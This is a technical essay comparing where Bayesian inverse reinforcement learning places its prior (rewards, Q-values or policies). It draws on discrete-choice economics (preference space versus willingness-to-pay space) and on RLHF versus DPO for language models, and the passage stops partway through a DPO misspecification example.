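The result requires short sequences. If the person can only compare complete futures that begin in a normal starting state, some potential shaping remains possible. The result also depends heavily on the form of the noise, because the observer infers the size of a difference in reward from how often people contradict themselves. If people never made mistakes, comparisons would reveal only the order of their preferences.

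### Restricting the rewards

If no more evidence is available, the designer can rule out some reward functions in advance. This always reduces the ambiguity, but whether it helps depends on the reason for the restriction. Each assumption below leaves only one reward function that fits the same unlimited data from the two rooms. The last two columns give the values of the two plans after the electrician rewires B.

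| Assumption | A, green | A, red | B, green | B, red | Stay in B | Go to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red gives no reward | 0.53 | 0 | −0.53 | 0 | 0 | 4.21 |
| Green gives no reward | 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Only the room matters, and B gives no reward | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

What the program does depends on which action's reward the designer sets to zero. If the designer chooses red, the program takes the person to A, and if the designer chooses green, it leaves them in B. The designer therefore needs some reason to think that the chosen button gives no reward in either room.

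Setting B's reward to zero, on the other hand, is harmless once the designer has assumed that only the room matters, because it fixes a constant that affects neither decision. That assumption is the substantive one, and it may be reasonable if the buttons are identical and the trip takes no effort. Cao and colleagues give the conditions under which rewards that depend only on the state are identifiable. With deterministic dynamics, a chain must link every state to every other, and neighbouring states in the chain must be alternative destinations from some shared starting point. The two rooms satisfy this, because from A the person can end up in either.

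Unlike the two conventions about buttons, this assumption can conflict with the data. If only the room matters, the advantage of ending up in A instead of B is the same wherever the person starts, so they should choose A equally often from both rooms. The person in the first example, who pressed green 87% of the time in A and red 71% of the time in B, doesn't fit this prediction. The person who chooses A 73% of the time from both rooms does, but that doesn't show the assumption is true, because every other reward function in the table predicts the same presses.

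## What happened when researchers built more than one version?

In the two-room example, moving the prior from rewards to Q-values changes what a program does for the person. Researchers have also built working programs that start from rewards, Q-values or policies, and several papers compare them. These comparisons are weaker evidence about priors than they appear, because some changed several things at once and others hardly changed the prior.

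### Starting from rewards or from policies

Two papers from 2011, both by Constantin Rothkopf and Christos Dimitrakakis, use opposite starting points. In the earlier one, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis start from rewards. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It draws a reward function from the prior, in which every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
2. It draws a value for the Boltzmann scale β from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.
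3. It works out the optimal Q-function and applies the Boltzmann formula to get a policy.
4. It calculates how probable the recorded actions are under that policy. The better they fit, compared with the fit of the current hypothesis, the more likely the program is to switch to the new one.

The program runs for 10,000 rounds and discards the first 2,000. The hypotheses it visits in the remaining rounds approximate the posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the program on randomly generated environments and mazes, averaging over 100 runs. Its policies did better than the demonstrator's when measured by the demonstrator's own rewards. This is possible because the program infers what the demonstrator wants and then optimizes for it without repeating the demonstrator's mistakes.

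Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also tested PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's original Bayesian program, which improved only slightly on the reward function it started from. They blamed this on its "very restrictive prior". But the two programs differed in their likelihoods and starting points too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the prior's effect. The true rewards also came from the same family of distributions as the new program's prior, which gave that program an advantage.

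In their other paper, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf start from policies, which they consider more natural. They put a prior on policies and update it with the recorded actions, which requires no rewards. They then put a prior on ε, the most by which the person's policy may fall short of the best possible one in any state. In the version with an exponential prior, small values of ε are more probable than large ones.

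To get from policies to rewards, the program calculates how far each policy falls short under each candidate reward function. For a given ε, it keeps only the reward functions under which the shortfall is less than ε. It divides the probability among them according to a separate weighting over reward functions, then averages the results over all values of ε and all sampled policies.

This can lead to very different conclusions from the Boltzmann model. In the original example, the person is rewarded only for staying in A. Their Boltzmann policy is worth 7.5 from A and 6.5 from B, while the best possible values are 10 and 9, so it falls short by 2.5 from either state.

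Suppose the designer considers only this reward function and one in which all four rewards are zero, and weights them equally. If nothing is rewarded, every policy is optimal and the shortfall is zero. Under an exponential prior with a mean of 1, ε has a 92% chance of being below 2.5, in which case all the probability goes to the zero rewards. Otherwise the two reward functions share it equally. The program therefore assigns a 96% probability to the person not caring about anything, even when it is given their exact policy. Under the Boltzmann model, someone with zero rewards would press both buttons equally often, so a long record would rule out zero rewards.

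Every policy is optimal under a reward function that gives the same reward everywhere, so no behaviour can count as evidence against it. The prior therefore has to keep its probability low. In their experiments, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use rewards that sum to 1, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere but still allows the same positive reward everywhere.

Comparing the rewards that the two models infer would therefore be informative, but the comparison Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf published measures how much value the inferred policies lost as each model's program drew more samples. It uses the chain task, a row of five states with a reward of 0.2 at one end and 1 at the other. The demonstrator was a learning program that made a random move 1% of the time. When the demonstration was long, the program that started from policies was consistently better than simple imitation, while the one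 that started from rewards improved slowly.

This is mostly a difference in efficiency. The reward-based program draws reward functions without using the demonstration, then weights each by how well it predicts the recorded actions. As the demonstration gets longer, almost every draw gets a negligible weight. The policy-based program samples policies that already fit the demonstration. A better sampling method could speed up the reward-based program without changing its prior, so its slow improvement is no reason to prefer a prior on policies. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also prove a bound on the error in the policy-based program's value estimates, but it too concerns the number of samples.

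### Flat priors on two sets of weights

*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) comes closer to comparing a prior on rewards with a prior on Q-values. It describes each situation by features, such as the player's total in blackjack. One program calculates rewards as a weighted sum of these features, and the other calculates Q-values the same way. Both put a flat prior on the weights and report a MAP estimate, and neither is given the dynamics.

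The program that starts from rewards still needs Q-values to predict actions. It estimates them from the recorded moves, by looking for Q-values that match the reward for each move plus the discounted Q-value of the next recorded move. This is a linear calculation, so a fixed matrix C converts the reward weights into Q-value weights:

w_Q = C w_R

Both programs then maximize the same expression for the probability of the recorded actions. The only difference is that one searches over w_R and uses C w_R in place of w_Q, while the other searches over w_Q directly.

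With a flat prior, the MAP estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate, which doesn't depend on the parameterization. If C were invertible, the two programs would therefore agree on the best Q-function. Their full posteriors would also agree, because a linear conversion leaves a flat prior flat. The main candidate for explaining any difference between the programs is therefore the number of functions each can express. In the gridworld, the rewards had 64 weights and the Q-values had 320, one set of 64 for each of the five actions. The program that starts from Q-values can express every Q-function available to the program that starts from rewards, as well as others.

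Some of the differences may also come from when the search stopped. The blackjack and gridworld demonstrators always acted optimally. If some set of weights predicts every recorded action, increasing those weights keeps making the actions more probable. The likelihood then has no maximum, so the search returns whatever weights it has reached when it stops.

The results fit this explanation. Tossou and Dimitrakakis gave each program between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations and measured how much value its policy lost compared with the optimal one.

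- **Blackjack:** Both programs reached the performance of the optimal policy. The one that starts from rewards did better than the strongest competing method, which knew the rules of the game.
- **Gridworld:** On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, where 30% of moves went in a random direction, the program that starts from Q-values was slightly ahead of all the others when there were few demonstrations.
- **Tic-tac-toe:** Both programs learned to play optimally against an optimal opponent. Against a random opponent, both did better than the demonstrator, who played as if the opponent were perfect.

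In tic-tac-toe, an action's features were those of the board it produced, so rewards and Q-values had the same number of weights. The programs could therefore express the same functions if C was invertible, and the paper reports no important difference between them in this game.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis also tried non-flat priors, including one that favoured a few large weights. This would have come closer to testing the prior, but the search became difficult and preliminary results were no better. They mention that, among the models from 2011, the one that places its prior on rewards did best in these three domains, but they give no figures for the others. They measured the quality of the final policy. The program that starts from Q-values never calculates a reward function, so they could not compare the two programs' estimates of what the demonstrator wanted.

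### Computing in one space and believing in another

A program can search in a different space from the one in which its prior is defined. For example, a designer can define a prior over rewards and have the program search over Q-values. This makes the calculation faster without changing the assumptions about people, as long as the program converts the prior correctly.

At each step, ValueWalk, the 2024 program by Bajgar and colleagues, proposes a set of Q-values and finds the corresponding rewards by subtraction. It then evaluates the prior at the rewards and the likelihood at the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues prove that if ValueWalk runs for long enough, its reward samples follow the same posterior as those from a program that works with rewards throughout.

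Researchers compared ValueWalk and PolicyWalk on a grid of nine squares with 50 recorded steps, using the same prior on rewards for both. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two programs' samples for any of the nine rewards. This is evidence that ValueWalk's faster calculation gives the right answer. Because both programs used the same prior, the test doesn't show whether the choice between rewards and Q-values matters.

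Leaving the determinant out of the conversion did not significantly change the samples. This should happen whenever the data leave only one plausible optimal policy. The determinant is then the same for every plausible hypothesis, so it cancels out when the program rescales the posterior to add up to 1. Leaving it out should also make little difference when the remaining policies have similar determinants.

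Both conditions probably helped in the test grid, where the program had 50 recorded steps for nine squares and the walk ended at the goal. When moves are deterministic, a policy that reaches the goal from every square has no loops, so its determinant is 1 whatever route it takes.

The two rooms have no goal that ends the walk, so the determinant can matter more there. Suppose an observer's prior treats the rewards as independent, and the observer has learned only that green is the better button in A. The observer should then be 93% confident that red is the better button in B. A program that leaves out the determinant gives only 59%, because it overestimates the probability that the person would stay put in both rooms.

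When there are too many states to list, ValueWalk represents the Q-function with a neural network and samples the network's weights. The published algorithm for this case multiplies the prior on rewards by the likelihood, with no determinant. In effect, it combines the stated prior on rewards with a flat prior on the network's weights. Two networks that can express the same Q-functions could therefore give different posteriors, so the inferred beliefs about rewards depend partly on a choice the designer made for computational reasons.

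### Tying many rewards to one Q-function

Sampling is also slow. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, that AVRIL learned in 1 to 5 minutes. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) introduced AVRIL in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of drawing samples.

AVRIL trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation, and the other gives a single Q-value for each action. The program maximizes the sum over recorded moves of

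log P(a | s) − KL(q, prior) + λ log q( Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′) )

Here q is the fitted distribution over rewards, and s′ and a′ are the next recorded state and action. P(a | s) is the Boltzmann probability of the recorded action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes q for moving far from the prior on rewards. The last term calculates the reward that the Q-values imply and encourages q to give it a high density. The designer chooses λ, which sets how tightly the two networks are tied together.

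The prior is on rewards, but the program doesn't convert it to Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that training the two networks together is "theoretically suspect", because a Q-function belongs to one reward function and cannot represent a distribution of them. AVRIL still predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics in intensive care records more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

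In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues published QVIRL, a program that keeps a distribution over Q-values instead of a single estimate. It fits a joint normal distribution to the Q-values, including the correlations between them, and uses the Bellman equation to derive a distribution over rewards. It then balances predicting the recorded actions well against keeping the derived distribution close to the prior on rewards.

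QVIRL needs no separate determinant because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the same in every parameterization. The divergence depends on the ratio of two densities, and a change of variables multiplies both by the same Jacobian factor, which cancels. Apart from errors from its normal approximations, QVIRL therefore also computes with Q-values while defining its probability distributions over rewards.

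Bajgar and colleagues compared the programs on 100 random grids of 64 squares each. Each program received five demonstrations of at most five steps, so it had no direct evidence about behaviour in most squares. They used ValueWalk as the reference because its samples come from the true posterior.

| Program | True reward inside the 90% interval | Demonstrator's action probability inside the 90% interval | Score of the resulting policy |
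|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 91% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 91% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% | −22 |

The policies in the last column maximize the average inferred reward. A score of 0 corresponds to acting at random, and 100 to acting optimally for the true rewards. The policy based on AVRIL's average rewards scored below 0, so it did worse than acting at random.

AVRIL's intervals are too narrow because it ties the rewards to one Q-function and leaves out the uncertainty about which Q-function is right. Its results also depend heavily on λ. On a grid of nine squares with λ at 0.2, the standard deviation of the reward was below 0.2 in five squares, although it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ at 0.5, almost all the remaining uncertainty disappeared, and with λ at 0.1, the posterior was essentially the prior. For the 100 grids, Bajgar and colleagues chose the λ that brought AVRIL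 closest to the reference on ten separate grids, which gave AVRIL an advantage in the comparison.

AVRIL and ValueWalk had the same prior, so the difference between their reward estimates on the small grid comes from how they calculate them. AVRIL's estimates stayed close to zero, which a user could easily mistake for the effect of a strong prior. Its single Q-function still predicted the demonstrator's actions on that grid reasonably well.

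### What the intervals test

QVIRL's 90% is the ideal result, but it doesn't show that a prior on rewards is the right choice. Bajgar and colleagues drew the true reward for each square from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, and gave the programs the same distribution as their prior. They also told the programs how reliably the demonstrator chose the better action. When the prior and the likelihood match the process that produced the data, 90% intervals from a correct Bayesian calculation contain the truth 90% of the time on average. The experiment therefore tests the calculation, as intended.

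The two rooms show how much a mismatched prior could matter. In a hypothetical population where rewards are independent standard normals, some people press green 73% of the time in A and red 73% of the time in B. A program has unlimited data on these people, and so has their exact frequencies, but it puts independent standard normal priors on Q-values instead of rewards. Its 90% interval for the reward for staying in A runs from −0.07 to 0.17. Only about 12% of these people have a true reward in that range, even though the program calculates correctly.

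If we swap the two, so that Q-values are independent in the population and the program's prior is on rewards, the interval for the reward for staying in A runs from −0.30 to 1.35. It contains the true reward almost every time but is about seven times as wide as it needs to be, whereas the other program's interval is far too narrow.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published IRL experiment appears to change only where the prior is placed and then measure the inferred rewards. Syed and Schapire tested their value-based prior on policies, but they measured how quickly a program learns the demonstrator's policy. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a uniform prior on rewards and leaves the effects of other priors to future work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse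 and Abate (2024) vary the assumed link between rewards and behaviour rather than the prior, and find that very small errors in that link can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards.

The experiment would not be hard to run on small grids. ValueWalk already evaluates a bell curve at the rewards and multiplies the result by the determinant. Evaluating the bell curve at the Q-values instead, without the determinant, would put the prior on Q-values rather than rewards. The demonstrations, likelihood and sampling method could all stay the same.

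The researchers would have to decide how wide to make each bell curve, since a standard deviation of 10 means something different for a single reward than for a discounted total. They could match the average spread of the rewards under the two priors, or try several widths for each. They would also need to test the inferred rewards in a grid with different dynamics, because two programs that had learned the demonstrator's policy equally well would score similarly in the original grid even if they had inferred different rewards.

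## How have economists dealt with the same choice when measuring what people will pay?

Economists have often run a similar experiment on shoppers and travellers. They fit two models to the same choices, assume a convenient distribution for a different quantity in each, and compare the resulting estimates of how much people will pay.

Their discrete choice models use the Boltzmann formula with its scale set to 1. If a commuter can travel by bus, train or car, the model gives each option a value

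V = β_cost × cost + β_time × time + …

Both coefficients are normally negative. Willingness to pay (WTP) for a shorter journey is the ratio β_time / β_cost. If an extra minute lowers an option's value by 0.05 and an extra pound lowers it by 0.25, the commuter would pay 20p to save a minute. Transport planners use such figures to decide whether a faster road or railway is worth building.

### One model written in two ways

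An analyst who works in "preference space" estimates β_cost and β_time and then divides one by the other. In "WTP space", the analyst takes the cost coefficient outside a bracket,

V = β_cost × (cost + w × time + …)

and estimates w, the willingness to pay, directly. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, compares this to measuring time in hours instead of minutes, which nobody would call a different model.

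If everyone has the same coefficients, the two versions fit equally well and give the same WTP, because maximum likelihood doesn't depend on the parameterization. Hess explains that the standard errors agree too, because the delta method, the usual formula for the standard error of a ratio, gives exactly the same figure as estimating w directly.

In a paper on *logitr*, a software package for these models, Helveston (2022) gives an example with 2,412 yogurt purchases by 100 households. In preference space, the price coefficient is −0.367 and Yoplait's coefficient is 0.735 higher than Dannon's, so the average household would pay $2.00 more for Yoplait (0.735 / 0.367). The estimate in WTP space is also $2.00, and both versions have a log-likelihood of −2,656.888. The estimate's standard error is 0.143 in preference space and 0.142 in WTP space. The two probably differ because *logitr* simulates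 the one for preference space, a method that Hess advises against for ratios.

### When people differ

Coefficients differ from commuter to commuter, so most analysts now use a mixed logit model, which allows for this variation. The analyst chooses a family of distributions for the coefficients, such as the normal, and estimates the mean and spread from the data.

Train and Weeks (2005), in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to-Pay Space*, point out that any distribution of coefficients corresponds to some distribution of willingness to pay, and vice versa. But in practice analysts choose convenient families of distributions, and assuming that coefficients are normally distributed is different from assuming that willingness to pay is.

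Suppose an analyst gives the cost and time coefficients independent normal distributions, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the cost coefficient. Zero is two standard deviations above the mean cost coefficient, so the model implies that 2.3% of people would rather pay more for the same journey.

The ratio of the coefficients also has no finite mean or variance, because some people's cost coefficients are almost zero. About 0.2% of people have a cost coefficient within 0.01 of zero, which makes their WTP at least 100 times the usual size. About 0.02% are within 0.001 of zero, where WTP is at least 1,000 times the usual size. Each time the distance from zero shrinks tenfold, there are a tenth as many people, but their WTP is ten times as large. Each step therefore adds about the same amount to the average size of WTP, and the total grows without limit. A simulation will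 still produce a mean because it draws a finite number of people, so the analyst may not notice the problem.

Helveston shows the effect in the yogurt data. If the value of each brand follows a normal distribution across households and the price coefficient is the same for everyone, preference space and WTP space give the same distribution of WTP for Yoplait. When Helveston lets the price coefficient follow a normal distribution too, the variance of WTP rises about a hundredfold in preference space but barely changes in WTP space.

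Economists can keep the cost coefficient negative for everyone by giving its absolute value a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of that value is normally distributed. If the coefficients are independent, WTP also has a finite mean. But some cost coefficients can still be very close to zero, so a few enormous values of WTP can dominate the average.

The analyst can learn little about these extreme cases from the data. If two trains are equally fast and one is £10 cheaper, someone with a cost coefficient of −0.01 chooses the cheaper one 52.5% of the time, and someone with a coefficient of −0.001 chooses it 50.2% of the time. It would take thousands of choices to tell these two people apart, although the second would pay ten times as much as the first to save a minute. The number of such people in the model therefore depends heavily on the family of distributions the analyst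 picked.

### Does one space fit better?

Train and Weeks used survey data on choices between fossil-fuel, hybrid and electric cars. They fitted models with normal and lognormal distributions in both preference space and WTP space. The models in preference space fitted the choices better, but their distributions of WTP were less reasonable. Train and Weeks concluded that researchers needed to find distributions that fitted the choices well and also gave reasonable distributions of WTP.

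Scarpa, Thiene and Train (2006), in *Utility in WTP space*, found no such trade-off in data on real trips. They asked 858 members of the Italian Alpine Club about 9,221 day trips to 18 mountain destinations, and calculated the cost of each trip from the driving distance. The cost coefficient was lognormal in both spaces. The other coefficients were normal in preference space, and the WTPs were normal in WTP space. The Bayesian estimates gave these log-likelihoods, where a number closer to zero means a better fit:

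| | Independent coefficients | Correlated coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Preference space | −20,773.59 | −20,383.65 |
| WTP space | −20,470.89 | −20,325.55 |

WTP space fits better in both columns, but its lead in log-likelihood falls from 303 points to 58 when the coefficients can be correlated. Most of its apparent advantage therefore came from assuming that the coefficients were independent. The estimation method mattered about as much. When Scarpa and colleagues fitted the independent model in preference space by maximum likelihood, its log-likelihood rose by 304 points, although WTP space still fit better under that method.

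The models in WTP space also gave more believable valuations. One of the models in preference space implied that a tenth of the club's members would pay more than €20 to avoid one extra level of difficulty on a three-level scale. With correlated coefficients, the standard deviation of WTP for an extra alpine shelter was €1.29 in preference space and €0.51 in WTP space.

Choice Modelling Academy's *Working in willingness-to-pay (WTP) space* (2025) compares lognormal distributions in the two spaces, using a teaching example on transport choice. Preference space fits better this time, with a log-likelihood of −1,445.69 against −1,457.14. The mean value of travel time is 40.19 in preference space (standard deviation 57.69) and 22.34 in WTP space (standard deviation 16.46). A planner who used the higher mean would value the time saved by a faster railway 80% more.

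Hess lists four studies that found a better fit in preference space, four that found a better fit in WTP space, and one with mixed results. Several of them treated the result as evidence for one space over the other. Hess argues that this is a mistake, because the researchers were comparing distributions. A lognormal distribution of time coefficients and a lognormal distribution of WTP are different claims about commuters, and either may fit the data better.

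Some differences in fit may come from the search for the best estimates rather than from the distributions. Mixed logit models often have several local peaks in the likelihood, and a search can stop at one that isn't the highest. Helveston ran searches from ten different starting points in each space for the yogurt model with a single price coefficient, which is the same model in both spaces. The best log-likelihood was −1,239.294 in both, but only one search in preference space and two in WTP space reached it. Someone who had run only the first search in each space would have found −1,266.550 in preference space and −1,256.886 in WTP space, and might have reported that WTP space fits better by about ten points.

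### When the two spaces give the same model

Hess's paper rests on what he calls the equivalence principle. When the random part of the choices is the same in both versions, the two are the same model if and only if they imply, for each person, the same starting value for each option and the same effect of each attribute on that value. If these effects vary randomly between people, their joint distribution must also be the same in both versions.

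Agreeing about everyone's willingness to pay (WTP) is not enough to predict their choices. Suppose one commuter has a cost coefficient of −0.25 per pound and a time coefficient of −0.05 per minute, and another has −2.5 and −0.5. Both would pay 20p to save a minute. But if two trains are equally fast and one is £1 cheaper, the first commuter chooses the cheaper train 56% of the time and the second chooses it 92% of the time.

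The principle also shows where to put the effect of income. Richer people usually mind spending money less, so an analyst in preference space might multiply the cost coefficient by a factor that falls as income rises. To build the same model in WTP space, the analyst has to multiply cost by this factor inside the bracket. If the factor multiplies the whole bracket instead, income changes the effects of cost and time by the same proportion and cancels out of their ratio, so the model predicts that rich and poor commuters would pay the same amount to save a minute. Hess says that Helveston was wrong to claim that WTP space cannot represent groups with different sensitivities to price, because the factor inside the bracket lets price sensitivity differ between groups.

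For coefficients that vary randomly, the answer depends on the kind of distribution:

| How the coefficients vary | Same model in both spaces? |
|---|---|
| Several groups, each with its own full set of coefficients | Yes, unless a group ignores cost |
| A short list of possible values for each coefficient separately | No |
| One cost coefficient for everyone, with the others normal or lognormal | Yes |
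| All lognormal, with every correlation estimated | Yes |
| All lognormal and independent | No |

Grouping people works because everyone in a group has the same coefficients, so the analyst can convert each group's coefficients to willingness to pay separately. Willingness to pay is undefined for a group that ignores cost, because calculating it would mean dividing by a cost coefficient of zero.

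The possible combinations of values depend on whether the analyst lists time coefficients or WTPs alongside the cost coefficients. Two cost coefficients and two time coefficients usually give four different WTPs, whereas two cost coefficients and two WTPs usually give four different time coefficients.

Lognormal coefficients can match because logarithms turn a ratio into a subtraction:

ln w = ln |β_time| − ln |β_cost|

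If the two logarithms on the right are jointly normal, then ln w and ln |β_cost| are jointly normal too. The conversion therefore turns one lognormal model into another, as long as the analyst estimates all the correlations. The two models have the same maximum likelihood, so if one seems to fit better, either a search for the maximum stopped early or the simulations used too few draws.

### Independence is an assumption about people

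The conversion usually changes the correlations, so a model with independent coefficients in one space has dependent ones in the other. In WTP space, the time coefficient is β_cost × w. If β_cost and w are independent, Hess shows that

Cov(β_time, β_cost) = mean of w × variance of β_cost

This is positive whenever the average person would pay to save time. The analyst therefore assumes that people who care more about cost also care more about time. An analyst who makes the coefficients independent in preference space assumes instead that people who care more about cost would pay less to save time. If the logarithms of the two independent quantities have equal spreads in each case, the correlation between ln |β_time| and ln |β_cost| is 0.71 in WTP space, and the correlation between ln w and ln |β_cost| is −0.71 in preference space.

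Either assumption could be reasonable. Some people choose more consistently than others, which makes all their coefficients larger but doesn't change the ratios between them. If this is the main difference between people, independence in WTP space is a good approximation. If people differ mainly in how much they mind spending money, their cost coefficients vary while their time coefficients stay much the same, so independence in preference space is more accurate.

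Analysts often don't make this choice deliberately. Helveston's software treats the coefficients as independent unless the user asks for correlations, and according to Hess, so does a widely available Stata program for estimating WTP models. Hess recommends that analysts report the implied distributions of both the coefficients and WTP, whichever space they use. *Mixed logit estimation of willingness to pay distributions* (Hole and Riise, 2010) compared the two spaces using data on which jobs Tanzanian clinical officers would choose. Hess notes that the published version found that allowing for correlation improved the fit more than changing the space did.

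Estimating all the correlations does not show what causes them. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, imagine that people's responses to rebates on appliances and to cheap loans have a correlation of 0.3. Some people may like any kind of financial incentive, which raises the correlation. Others may dislike borrowing and therefore prefer rebates, which lowers it. Differences in how consistently people choose would also raise it. Researchers can estimate the overall correlation of 0.3 from the data, but not how much each cause contributes.

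### What carries over to rewards and Q-functions

The equivalence principle applies directly to rewards and Q-functions, because the distribution is what matters and a designer can write the same one in either set of variables. Independence was as substantive an assumption in the two-room example as it is for commuters, whether the designer applied it to rewards or to Q-values.

Hess's result about lognormal coefficients has only a partial counterpart for rewards and Q-values. If the designer knows which policy is optimal, the conversion between rewards and Q-values is linear, so it turns any joint normal distribution into another, with both restricted to the values that make this policy optimal. If the designer is uncertain which policy is optimal, the maximum in the Bellman equation makes the conversion nonlinear, and a normal distribution generally does not stay normal.

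The designer also has to supply the six correlations between the four rewards. An economist can estimate such correlations from hundreds of people who each make several choices. A program that observes one person has only one set of rewards to learn about, so it cannot estimate how they correlate across the population.

Economists can also test their distributions, because a distribution of coefficients across a population predicts that population's choices. In Choice Modelling Academy's example, the recorded choices are about 94,000 times as probable under the better-fitting model. Caputo, Scarpa and colleagues use data from two experiments on choosing beef, and more flexible distributions, to question the usual assumption that tastes are normally distributed. In the two rooms, by contrast, more presses by the same person could not settle the disagreement about rewards.

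Observing many people in the two rooms would help only partly. If 1,000 patient people each had independent standard normal rewards, staying put would be the best policy for about 24 of them. If they had independent Q-values instead, it would be best for about 250. A researcher who recorded everyone's presses could easily tell which figure was closer and reject one of the priors.

But this would test only what the prior implies about behaviour. If the researcher applied a different amount of potential shaping to each of the 1,000 people, the distribution of rewards would change but everyone would behave exactly as before. If the researcher had assumed independent normal rewards, the program would still estimate how much people differ in their liking for room A, but part of that estimate would come from the independence assumption, not from the presses.

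Willingness to pay (WTP) is easier to learn because it affects what people choose. An analyst can ask a commuter to choose between trains with different prices and journey times, and with enough choices can estimate the commuter's WTP unless the cost coefficient is zero. WTP is also an amount of money, so people can judge whether it is plausible. Scarpa and colleagues could reject valuations such as €20 for an easier trail because they knew roughly what a day in the mountains is worth. Few designers would know whether a reward of 0.525 for staying in room A is too high.

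## Does it matter whether a language model learns preferences as a reward or as a policy?

A language model is a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers who train one on people's preferences can either fit a reward function to people's judgements and then train the policy to score well on it, or fit the policy to the judgements directly. The two methods give the same result under ideal conditions, but in practice they generalize differently. Researchers can measure the difference by testing both on judgements left out of the training data.

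### Learning from comparisons

Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers. They have it write two responses to the same prompt and ask someone which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, links these choices to rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the reward. This is the Boltzmann model with two options and a scale of 1. Fitting the rewards by maximum likelihood means minimizing the average of −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected.

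In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit an explicit reward model first. They take a copy of the language model and replace the last layer, which produces word probabilities, with one that produces a single number. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the original language model so that it maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy π is the model in training, and the reference π_ref is the model as it was before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler term penalizes π for moving away from π_ref, because the reward model may be unreliable far from π_ref. The designer chooses the strength of the penalty, τ, which papers usually call β.

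### Rewriting the reward as a policy

If the policy can be any probability distribution, this maximization has an exact solution. Writing out the Kullback–Leibler term and combining the logarithms turns the objective into

τ ln Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential of its scaled reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

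r(x, y) = τ ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + τ ln Z(x)

Z(x) would be very hard to compute, because it adds up every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to remove the reward model altogether. Their method, DPO, puts the log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward and trains the language model on the comparisons directly:

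−ln σ( τ ln( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − τ ln( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

The scaled log-ratio is an implicit reward model, because anyone with the two language models can calculate it.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy gives the short one 80% and the long one 20%. People prefer the long one 73% of the time, so its reward is 1 higher. With τ at 0.5, RLHF multiplies the odds of the long response by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 65%. DPO fits a policy whose log-ratios for the two responses differ by 2, since 0.5 × 2 = 1, and this also gives the long response a probability of 65%.

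As with the two rooms, the data do not fully determine the reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy. An explicit reward model can end up with any constant, while the implicit one has to use the constant that makes Z(x) equal to 1. The constant doesn't matter when the model only has to choose among responses to a single prompt. But a developer who used either model to judge which of two prompts had left a user better off would be relying on a number that the comparisons do not determine.

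### When the two methods agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under three conditions. The explicit reward model and the policy must be able to express the same reward functions, training must find the best fit exactly, and the language model must be able to represent the policies that solve the two problems. The result holds for any number of comparisons. The proof relies on the fact that maximum likelihood gives the same answer in every parameterization.

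In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add the condition that the best RLHF policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This can fail when the reference is poor. In the example with two responses, raising τ to 1 leaves the long response at 40%, although people prefer it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods then pursue different objectives. However, their own formula gives the best RLHF policy the same log-ratios that DPO fits when comparisons are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model, so both methods leave the long response at 40%. The example is a good reason to worry about a strong penalty and a poor reference, but the concern applies to both methods.

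### Policies that cannot express the reward

The condition about expressing the same rewards is harder to satisfy. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it cannot represent every policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward function the policy can express, and which one is closest depends on how often people compared each pair of responses.

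Their example has a single prompt and three responses with rewards of 3 (best), 2 (good) and 1 (poor). The policy has one adjustable number, θ. It gives the best response a weight of exp(−θ), the good one exp(θ) and the poor one 1, then divides each weight by the total to get a probability. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. Making the good response more likely relative to the poor one means increasing θ, which always lowers the best response's probability.

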